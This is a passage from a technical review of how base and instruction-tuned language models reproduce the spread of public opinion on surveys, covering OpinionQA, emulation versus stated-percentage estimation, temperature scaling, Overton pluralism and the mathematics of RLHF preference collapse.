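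Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern throughout the census data, where models looked most similar to the subgroups whose answers had the highest entropy. They then used it to explain OpinionQA's results. Base models matched low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics best, and these groups' answers are the closest to uniform among the income, ideology and religious groups. People aged 65 or over and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, have the least uniform answers among the age and marital-status groups. This explains the results more simply than the suggestion that the web contains more text by low-income moderates.

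Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift of tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be a product of ordering and letter biases. OpinionQA's own robustness check is evidence against this. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options once for each question, used the same order for all nine models, and recalculated the scores for every group:

| Group | davinci, Pew's order | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, Pew's order | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
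|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.708 |

The base model davinci was closest to moderates in both versions, as the entropy explanation predicts. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals in both, and its gap between liberals and the very conservative grew from 0.060 to 0.069. A preference for the letter A cannot easily produce that result when the letters no longer correspond to fixed answers.

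The same check is less reassuring about base models. Shuffling cut the gap between their highest and lowest overall scores from 0.033 to 0.010, although the largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Models that all answer almost uniformly would be expected to have nearly identical scores. The base models still scored higher than OpenAI's tuned models after shuffling, but this does not show whether they know anything about opinion, because shuffling would not change the score of a model that answers uniformly.

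### Tuned models after reordering

After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orderings of the answer choices, tuned models' answers were less uniform than base models'. Their entropy also varied much more from question to question, but it was generally higher than the entropy of people's answers. Most tuned models were no closer to the census than base models were. Tuning clearly reduced the distance only among models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniformly random answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

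High entropy after reordering does not contradict the narrowing found in other studies. A tuned model can put 97 percent of its probability on the same letter in every prompt and still have a broad average distribution over answers if that letter stands for different answers in different prompts.

The comparison with a uniform responder is also harsher than it looks, because a model fails if it is closer to uniform than to people. If 90 percent of people say yes and a model gives yes 65 percent, the model fails because it is 15 points from uniform and 25 points from people. But a uniform responder, at 50 percent, is 40 points from people, so the model's estimate is much better. This hardly matters for base models whose averages are almost exactly uniform, but GPT-4's 6 out of 25 may understate how well it predicts people's answers.

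More recent evidence suggests that reordering and rewording prompts can bring out some of a tuned model's information about opinion. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports an experiment in which tuned models were given personas, and the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona varied from call to call. For Qwen3-8B, the total variation distance between the pooled answers and the model's own stated percentages for the population fell from 0.507 to 0.291. The pooled answers were at a distance of 0.360 from a uniform responder. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Not every change to the prompt has this effect, since changing only whitespace, punctuation and the opening of the prompt barely affected answers in a related test with GPT-4o.

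### Answer letters and written answers

All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and most come from letter probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared letter probabilities with instruction-tuned models' written replies. The two often disagreed, and the researchers were especially worried about sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse. The letter probabilities also changed more with the prompt's format and were more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more robust to changes in the question. For Mistral, the only model in that study whose letter probabilities matched its written answers, both methods were about equally robust.

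A model may express a different opinion when it has no answer options to choose from. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested models on propositions from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on political axes. Mistral always agreed with one proposition in the multiple-choice format and always disagreed with it when asked to write freely. GPT-3.5 took neither side in 1.9 percent of multiple-choice cases and 8.7 percent of open-ended ones. Small changes to the prompt also had a large influence on the open-ended answers, so free text is an imperfect measure of opinion too.

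Given these studies, answer letters may misrepresent both base and tuned models. The base model's spread may come from letter biases, and the tuned model's narrow answer may differ from what it would write. Comparing their free-text answers avoids the effects of the letters and their order.

### Free-text answers from three model pairs

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Emulate or Estimate?* with three open base models and their tuned versions: Qwen3-14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. They used 59 four-option questions on economic subjects from a September 2019 Pew survey. They dropped refusals and compared the models with people under seven conditions: all respondents, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants, and people with upper incomes.

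The researchers separated emulation from estimation. In emulation, a model answers as one respondent many times, and the researchers count the answers. In estimation, a model directly states what share of people would choose each option.

For emulation, the prompt left out the answer options. Base models continued an interview transcript, in which an earlier exchange could establish that the participant was, for example, a Democrat. Tuned models were told to simulate a participant with that attribute. When there was no attribute, the instruction asked for the full range of American opinion. Each model wrote 100 replies per question, and a judge model assigned each reply to one of the survey's options. The researchers raised the tuned models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

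The estimation prompt did list the options. Base models completed a partly written set of percentages several times, and the researchers averaged the results, while tuned models stated their percentages once.

The table gives the average error over the seven conditions. Lower is better, and the Wasserstein distance can be at most 3.

| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
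|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (tuned) | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Uniform responder | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

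Base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, under all seven conditions and by both distance measures. The tuned models' replies were also more alike. Despite the high temperature, the overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of replies was 8 to 14 times higher for tuned models than for their base versions.

The tuned models were generally better at estimation, as other studies have found. The exception was the Olmo 7B pair, where both versions did about equally badly and neither beat a uniform responder on average. The two larger base models beat the uniform responder, so they had some information about public opinion before tuning.

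Grief-Albert and colleagues also tried letter probabilities on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Base models matched people better than tuned ones did at every size, but the 14B base model was nearly as far from people as a uniform responder. In free text, the same base model's Wasserstein error was about a fifth lower than a uniform responder's. So a near-uniform result from letter probabilities does not prove that a base model has no information about opinion.

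Whether base models beat a uniform responder depends heavily on the distance metric. In 21 comparisons, covering three base models under seven conditions, the base model had lower error in 20 on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 on total variation. The one exception on Wasserstein distance was Qwen3-14B answering as a very conservative person, with an error of 0.503 against 0.498 for the uniform responder.

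Those 11 wins are unevenly distributed. All three base models beat a uniform responder for Democrats and the very liberal, and none did for Republicans or the very conservative. The base models' errors differed modestly between the two sides, at 0.24 to 0.28 for the liberal groups and 0.27 to 0.30 for the conservative ones. The uniform responder's error differed more, at 0.33 and 0.34 for the liberal groups and 0.25 and 0.24 for the conservative ones. The base models therefore did better than the uniform responder mainly where people's answers were far from evenly divided.

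Differences between groups are better evidence of knowledge, because a model that guesses uniformly would give every group the same distribution of answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each pair of the six groups, in people and in the models, and compared the two rankings of the 15 pairs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order of distance in the model as in people.

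| Model | Rank correlation, base | Rank correlation, tuned | Size of differences, base | Size of differences, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The last two columns show values relative to people, so 1 would be correct. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while tuned models doubled them. A tuned model simulating Republicans and Democrats therefore exaggerates how much the parties disagree, even though it leaves out much of the disagreement within each party. In the Olmo 32B pair, the base model was hardly better than the tuned model at ranking the differences, so its advantage there is in estimating their size.

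The figure of 70 percent is probably too high, because it includes sampling noise. Suppose two groups had identical opinions, split as in the newspaper example, and each supplied 80 usable replies per question. By a rough calculation, their measured distributions would still differ by about 0.1 in total variation by chance. But noise would not make the right pairs of groups look furthest apart.

The judge model is another source of error. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared its decisions on 200 replies with those of a member of the research team. The two agreed on 74 percent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the 146 replies that both could assign to an option, kappa was 0.72. On average, the judge could not match 13 to 21 percent of the base models' replies to any option, and the base models' distributions leave these out.

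The study's 59 questions are all about economics, where opinion in the US follows party lines closely, and base models may do worse at telling groups apart on less partisan subjects. The answers date from 2019, while the models' training text extends to 2024 or 2025, so some of the error may reflect real changes in opinion. The largest models compared have 32 billion parameters each. Developers do not release the base versions of frontier models, so outside researchers can't check whether the same trade-off holds for them.

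### How much of the advantage survives

The errors in *Emulate or Estimate?* can be used to estimate roughly how much of the base models' lead comes from spread and how much from knowledge. The table shows how much lower the emulation error is for a base model than for its tuned version, and how much lower than the tuned version's it would be for a uniform responder, whose lead comes from spread alone.

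| Pair | Base model's lead, total variation | Uniform responder's lead, total variation | Base model's lead, Wasserstein | Uniform responder's lead, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.195 | 0.187 | 0.246 | 0.121 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.158 | −0.009 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.061 |

Measured by total variation, spread accounts for at least four fifths of the base models' lead, and for all of it in the Olmo 32B pair. Measured by the Wasserstein distance, it accounts for about half of the lead for Qwen, a third for Olmo 32B and none for Olmo 7B. The base models therefore often put their probability near the options that people choose, but estimate each option's share poorly. In Sorensen and colleagues' test with shuffled labels, which used a third distance, spread also accounted for no more than about half of the base models' lead.

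Neither distance is a perfect test. A model can get a low Wasserstein distance by favouring the middle options, which is a safe guess when people's answers cluster there. Total variation slightly overstates base models' error, because their distributions are estimated from a limited number of replies. A perfect emulator with 80 usable replies per question would have an error of about 0.075 on the newspaper question, whereas the uniform responder has no sampling noise.

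Base models also have trouble producing a distribution stated in the prompt, which limits how precise we can expect them to be. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, one prompt asked for five options with shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. Over 200 draws, three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters missed these shares by 0.30 to 0.36 in total variation, no better than a uniform responder, which would miss by 0.30. With two options at 70 and 30 percent, the base models missed by 0.03 to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a uniform responder.

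Base models have been found to emulate a population better than their tuned versions, both when they answer with letters and when they answer in free text. But a high representativeness score does not show that a base model has learned the distribution of opinion. Most of its advantage on total variation comes from not putting all its probability on one answer. Its output also partly reflects which answers are popular and which groups disagree most, but the best evidence for that comes from 59 questions on one subject and three pairs of models.

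## What tuned models still know about the spread of opinion

When a tuned model puts 97 percent of its probability on one answer, tuning may have erased its information about how people disagree, or the model may still have that information and not use it when it picks an answer. Researchers can test this by asking tuned models about the distribution in other ways. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, two of the three tuned models stated the public's percentages more accurately than their base models did, which is one sign that the information survives.

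### Three ways of asking for a distribution

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) starts with a task that needs no knowledge of the public. The researchers told a model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to the tokens H and T were far off, and ignorance can't explain the error because the correct figure was in the prompt. The results were much closer to that figure when the researchers asked the model to produce a run of 30 flips or write out the probabilities.

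The researchers then used the same three methods on survey questions:

- For letter probabilities, they read the probability of each answer letter, as OpinionQA does.
- For a sampled sequence, the model wrote 30 answers in a row, such as ABBBAAB, and the researchers counted the letters.
- For stated percentages, the model wrote down what share of a group would choose each option.

The researchers tested five tuned models on 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries disagree most, and a new set of questions about books. For the new set, which is less directly political, 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235.

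The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers, where lower is better. The averages cover prompts that only named a group, such as Democrats, and prompts that also gave the group's real percentages on five similar questions.

| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
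| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Uniform responder | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

Stated percentages were the most accurate method for every model. Letter probabilities were less accurate than a baseline that gives every answer equal probability, for all three models that have them. A researcher who looked only at GPT-4's letter probabilities would underestimate how well it can predict public opinion, because its stated percentages have less than half the error.

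Some of the gap between sequences and stated percentages is noise. With 30 draws, even a perfect simulator would miss the true shares by 0.115 on average. By a rough calculation, that noise could account for about half of GPT-4's gap but less than a third of Opus's. The rest of Opus's gap suggests that it has trouble producing a distribution that it can describe.

Half of the prompts included five real survey results, which lowered the error for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The averages for stated percentages therefore partly measure how well a model can extrapolate from data it is given. Meister and colleagues tested no base models, so their results show a gap in tuned models between describing a distribution of opinions and sampling from it, but do not show that tuning created the gap.

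### Human guesses as a baseline

To judge whether an error of about 0.2 is good, Meister and colleagues had crowd workers do the same task. The workers estimated the percentages for the OpinionQA and book questions from the same three kinds of prompt as the models, including one that named no group. The researchers collected four estimates per question and left out the international questions, because the workers could not be expected to know opinion in other countries.

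On these two datasets, GPT-4's stated percentages had a lower average error (0.204) than people's estimates (0.250), and its 30-answer sequences had a slightly lower one (0.237). GPT-3.5 Turbo's stated percentages had a slightly higher error than people's estimates (0.259).

Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging. People are known to be poor at guessing what supporters of the other party think, so their guesses are no substitute for a survey. An error of 0.204 means that about a fifth of the probability is on the wrong options. But the result helps show what survives tuning, since GPT-4 can describe disagreement at least as well as a typical crowd worker, even though its answer letters reveal little of it.

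The models' estimates also contained stereotypes. When told to answer as Democrats, the models on average gave "very unlikely" for 13 percent of the book ratings and "very likely" for 25 percent. The Democrats in the study gave those ratings 33 and 12 percent of the time. Including real answers to similar questions in the prompt made this error much smaller.

### When the stated percentages contradict the answer

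The answer a model gives can differ from the one it estimates is most common in a population. Liu and colleagues compared the two in three open tuned models prompted to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. On 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option whose letter had the highest probability. A model could therefore estimate that "a great deal" is the most common answer to the newspaper question and still choose "a fair amount" nearly every time.

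On OpinionQA's scale, the stated percentages scored between 0.84 and 0.88 and the letter probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80. This advantage is almost entirely in the shape of the distribution, because the stated percentages were hardly better at identifying the most popular answer. Liu and colleagues gave each method 1 point for choosing the right option and less the further its choice was from that option. The stated percentages averaged 0.77 to 0.81 and the letters 0.75 to 0.81, and for Llama 3.1 70B the letters did better.

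Part of that advantage comes from the flatness of the stated percentages. Across six tuned models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, the average normalized entropy was 0.85 for stated percentages, 0.75 for people and 0.32 for letter probabilities. Stated percentages were closer to the human value than letter probabilities were in all six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are newer than the models in the 2024 study.

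Comparing the models with a uniform responder helps to separate knowledge of opinion from the score that any flat distribution would get. When the prompt named no country, the percentages stated by the three open models scored 0.89 to 0.91 against American answers, compared with 0.80 for a uniform responder. Against Mongolian answers they scored 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a uniform responder. Although the models' scores for the two countries are similar, their percentages contain a good deal of information about American opinion and very little about Mongolian opinion.

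Liu and colleagues wanted one distribution with the shape of the stated percentages and the top answer of the letters, so they averaged the two:

D = w × L + (1 − w) × S

where L is the distribution from the letters, S the stated percentages and w a weight between 0 and 1. They fitted w separately for each model and dataset with a loss that has two parts. One part grows as D moves away from the stated percentages. The other is zero while the letters' top answer is also the top answer in D, and grows as another option overtakes it. A further setting controls how much the second part counts.

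With this method, the top answer in D matched the top letter on 95.6 percent of questions, up from 71.6 percent for the stated percentages alone. The total variation distance from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338, so the match to people's answers got worse. The average entropy of D was 0.73, close to the 0.75 for people.

The newspaper question shows why the error rises. Suppose the tuned model puts 1, 97, 1 and 1 percent on the letters but gives 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent as its stated percentages. The stated percentages rank the wrong option first, but they are only 0.05 from people's answers in total variation. With w at 0.4, about what Liu and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o on OpinionQA, the average of the two distributions is 21, 57, 12 and 9 percent. This average ranks the correct option first, but it is 0.22 from people's answers.

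The mixture therefore describes the model more fully but estimates public opinion less accurately. Liu and colleagues chose the setting that maximized agreement with the letters minus error, weighting a percentage point of each equally. Anyone who only wants to predict a survey has no reason to accept more error in return for more agreement. The mixture is more useful for ranking countries. With it, Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. In 10 of 12 tests, the new country scores also tracked the models' knowledge of everyday life in 11 countries more closely than the scores from stated percentages did.

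None of this changes the model. Someone who asks it for an opinion still gets the narrow answer.

### Training a tuned model on survey data

If tuning had permanently damaged a model's ability to spread its answers, the model should remain far behind its base version even after further training on survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave this training to Llama 2 7B and its Chat version, which Meta had tuned with RLHF. Their dataset, SubPOP, contains 3,229 training questions from Pew polls that OpinionQA does not include, with the answers of 22 demographic groups. They trained each model to match the probability of each answer letter to the share of a group that chose that answer.

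Suh and colleagues tested the results on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs. The General Social Survey questions are a harder test because a different organization wrote them and chose the respondents.

| | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
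|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (tuned) | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |
| Uniform responder | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |

The errors are Wasserstein distances, so they are not comparable with the total variation figures from Meister and colleagues. They appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, although the formula that Suh and colleagues give does not divide by the largest possible distance. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, the uniform responder's undivided Wasserstein error on four-option questions was 0.582. Dividing that by 3, the largest possible distance, gives 0.19, which is close to the 0.178 here.

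Before the survey training, the tuned model did much worse than a uniform responder, which Suh and colleagues attribute to its tendency to put most of its probability on one letter, such as A. After the training, it almost matched the base model on OpinionQA, but on the General Social Survey, which was new to it, its error was still about a fifth higher than the base model's. With one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, it is hard to say whether tuning had removed something useful or the tuned model started further from the human answers.

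The training supplied thousands of real opinion distributions, so the tuned model's recovery does not prove that it had kept its earlier knowledge. It does show that a tuned model can still give spread-out answers. The target of the survey training also matters. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model on only the most popular answer to each question, its OpinionQA error was 0.163, hardly better than the original 0.173.

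Testing a model on groups outside its training data gives better evidence of prior knowledge, though Suh and colleagues report this test for the base model. The training data never mentioned a respondent's age, yet for each age group, training closed between 38 and 55 percent of the gap between the model's original error and the error from resampling the human respondents. Some of this improvement must come from better estimates of public opinion in general. But the trained model also roughly reproduced how people's answers differ by education level after seeing only two of the six levels, which it did not do before this training. It seems likely that the base model had already learned something about these groups that its letter probabilities did not reveal.

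### Answers that give both sides

A tuned model can also show disagreement within one long reply. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its Chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions, with five replies per question from each model. GPT-4 labeled each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side. Far more of the Chat model's replies received the label "both", and its five replies to a question were more likely to share a label.

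The Chat model's replies were also longer, at 412 words against 37. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning combines into one reply the views that a base model spreads over several, which lowers distributional pluralism and raises Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues had suggested in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that RLHF might have this effect if users prefer such replies.

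Lake and colleagues tested whether tuning had removed anything of value. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base reply was and how much of it the Chat reply covered, using 50 open-ended questions, mostly from web forums. Base replies with content missing from the Chat reply tended to be unhelpful. But GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, and it may rate an unpopular view as unhelpful because of how it is written.

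The study also has no human distribution to compare with. It shows that the spread of positions fell, but not that the base model's yes and no answers matched the public's. Some of the questions hardly have two sides, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring two things that a "both" label does not: coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that a reply includes, and validity, the share of the reply's viewpoints that people hold.

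Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, directly measured how well tuned models' replies cover the range of viewpoints on a question. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and used 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Each participant wrote an opinion on three questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well replies from eight tuned models represented it. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group them by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the reply an average rating of at least 4.

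The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covered between 35 and 41 percent of the viewpoints on average. Covering one viewpoint per question would score 17 percent, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so a typical reply covered roughly two. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, including a mixed position that about 5 percent of participants held, so a reply that covered only two would leave out four.

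When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the models' average score was higher, at 0.48. But a reply that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach.

These findings are compatible with those of Lake and colleagues, because a tuned model can present more sides than its base version and still omit most of what people think. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, so their scores cannot show whether tuning improved or reduced coverage.

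In the 2026 conference paper *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, Cheng, Tian and Xu dispute the idea that tuning simply removes variety. They found that tuned models sometimes had lower total entropy over their possible replies, counting both text and length. But after they controlled for length, task and model family, the link between entropy per token and variety of meaning was nearly three times as strong in tuned models. They interpret this as a sign that tuning reorganizes uncertainty so that more of it goes into differences of meaning.

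This claim concerns how efficiently a model uses its entropy. A model with little entropy left can use it efficiently and still give fewer positions than its base version. The measure also doesn't compare the model's answers with the public's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) names questions about values and creative writing as tasks where losing diversity risks imposing a single perspective.

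### Temperature and prompting

The simplest way to try to undo narrowing is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens a model's probabilities. In the first table, temperature scaling cut the error of GPT-4's letter probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the uniform responder's 0.363. Scaling adds no information, so GPT-4's letter probabilities must already have ranked the less popular options usefully, even though it gave those options almost no probability. This is among the best evidence that a narrowed model can still know about the spread of opinion.

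For Llama 3 70B, temperature scaling only reduced the error from 0.495 to 0.469. A very high temperature would have made its answers nearly uniform and reduced the error to about 0.363, so the temperature in that test was probably too low.

The settings available to users are lower still, since commercial interfaces allow temperatures only up to 2. Liu and colleagues tried that range with Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1 on OpinionQA. Judging from their scores, the average total variation error fell from 0.61 at temperature 0 to 0.47 at temperature 2. At temperature 2, the tuned model in the newspaper example would still put 77 percent on "a fair amount". Reducing its error from 0.62 to 0.09 would take a temperature of about 10. Even then, it would give equal shares to "a great deal" and "none at all", although 30 percent of people chose the first and 15 percent the second.

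Temperature also never changes which option is most likely, so it cannot correct a model that favours the wrong answer. In free text it acts on every token, so a setting high enough to vary the opinion may also garble the sentence. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the tuned models in *Emulate or Estimate?* gave much more repetitive replies than their base versions.

Asking for percentages works better. Meister and colleagues recommend that researchers who need simulated respondents have the model state the distribution, then draw answers from it with an ordinary random sampler. The prompt should include real results from similar questions if they are available. However, drawing answers separately for each question loses the connections between one person's answers, so a simulated respondent might oppose all gun laws on one question and support a ban on the next.

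Prompting a tuned model to take a particular side is less dependable. Lake and colleagues prompted a base model with example replies and hints about the content, and its replies were about as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's were to each other. This does not mean that a prompt can make a tuned model behave like a base one. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), training that rewards only one side of an issue narrows a model's default answer and makes it harder to steer towards other perspectives with a prompt.

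## Which training step narrows the distribution

Changing the prompt or the temperature recovers only part of a tuned model's information about how people disagree, so developers who want to avoid narrowing need to know which training step causes it. In models whose developers published the intermediate versions, the largest loss of variety mostly occurs during instruction tuning, before preference tuning starts, though few of these measurements concern opinions. People usually suspect RLHF, and there is a mathematical reason to do so.

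### Why prediction keeps a split and reward does not

In next-token training, a model pays a loss of −ln q for each token, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 60 percent of the people who write about a proposal support it and 40 percent oppose it. If the model gives support a probability of q, its average loss is

loss = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

If 60 percent of writers hold an opinion and the model gives it probability q, the expected loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 1.848 at q = 0.99. The minimum is at exactly 0.6, so the model does best by matching the split. Overconfidence raises the expected loss because the loss is large whenever one of the other 40 percent is writing.

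Real base models come close to this on average. When a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text, its average loss equals the average entropy of its own predictions. An overconfident model has a loss above its entropy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that loss and entropy are equal at the end of pretraining for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models (1 to 32 billion parameters) and the older open Pythia models. The average covers every kind of text, so it could still hide errors on opinions.

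Instruction tuning uses the same loss but different data. Its examples usually contain only one reply per prompt, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of 1. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) argues that, for this reason, the ideal instruction-tuned model is deterministic on its training prompts. *TMS* (2026) found that on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, instruction tuning improved accuracy on the first attempt but sharply reduced the entropy of the answers.

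The effect on opinions depends on the examples. If 100 similar prompts come with 60 replies in favour and 40 against, a model that cannot predict which kind will follow does best by assigning them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If one author or teacher model wrote all 100, the replies may all take the same side, and the model learns to take that side too.

Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on survey questions. Training on only the most popular answer to each question gave an error of 0.163 on OpinionQA. When they repeated each question with answers in roughly the same proportions as people's responses, the error fell to 0.110 with 50 repetitions and 0.107 with 100, almost as low as with training directly on the percentages. Ordinary next-token training can therefore teach a distribution of opinion if the data contain the disagreement.

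Reward maximization has no comparable tendency to match frequencies. If the two positions earn rewards r₁ and r₂, a model that takes the first with probability q has an expected reward of q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂. This is linear in q, so it is highest at q = 1 whenever r₁ is even slightly larger than r₂. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who split 51 to 49 between two replies. A model that maximized only the learned reward would always give the majority's reply.

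### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The standard RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting version, normally the instruction-tuned model. A higher β penalizes this drift more heavily.

The objective has an exact optimum, which Xiao and colleagues take from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for a reply y and r(y) is the reward, the best new probability is

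π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. For two replies, the new odds of the first over the second are the old odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

The rewards come from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers the first reply with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). If raters split 60/40 between two positions, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the reward gap r₁ − r₂ must be ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Tuning therefore multiplies the model's odds by 1.5^(1/β).

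If the model starts out evenly divided and β is 1, its odds go from 1 to 1.5, and it gives the majority position 60 percent of the time, as the raters would. A model that starts at 60/40 has odds of 1.5, which become 2.25, or 69 percent. If β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the 60/40 model's odds become about 86 and it gives the majority position about 99 percent of the time. The entropy of its answers falls from 0.97 bits to 0.09.

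The table gives the majority position's share after tuning for several starting points, always with raters who split 60/40.

| Share before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

A penalized objective doesn't always narrow the distribution. At β = 1, a model that starts at 40 percent ends up evenly divided, because the raters' preference cancels out its own. But at β = 0.1 the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, and the starting point has little effect. If raters split 51/49, an evenly divided model ends up answering 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

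The formula describes the optimum, but developers often stop training before the model reaches it. The size of β also means little by itself, because multiplying all the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

The example also assumes that raters choose between positions, but they choose between whole replies. Someone who opposes a proposal may still prefer a clear argument for it to a muddled one against it. If raters mostly judge clarity, two equally clear replies on opposite sides will get nearly the same reward, and tuning will hardly change how likely the model is to produce one rather than the other.

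### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when tuning leaves a minority preference with almost no probability. They attribute it to the starting model. If that model gives one position 99 percent of the time and raters prefer the other by 60 to 40, tuning at β = 1 lowers the first position's odds only from 99:1 to 66:1, so the model still gives it 98.5 percent of the time. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

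This narrowing would happen even if the reward model described the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not remove the bias, because the starting model's probabilities still multiply the result.

One experiment measured how lopsided real starting models are by having the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, a smaller Meta model, write two replies to each prompt and comparing the replies' probabilities. One reply nearly always had almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

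They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a reply 20 tokens longer than another is about 87 times less likely, and the shorter one gets 99 percent of their combined probability, even if both express the same opinion. The experiment therefore shows that a tuned model inherits strong preferences between particular texts, but it is only indirect evidence about minority opinions.

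Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that makes the model's optimum equal to the raters' preferences. They looked for a function R of the model's own probability π that, when added to the reward, gives the optimum π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). The condition for the optimum leads to a differential equation:

π R″(π) + 2 R′(π) + 1/π = 0

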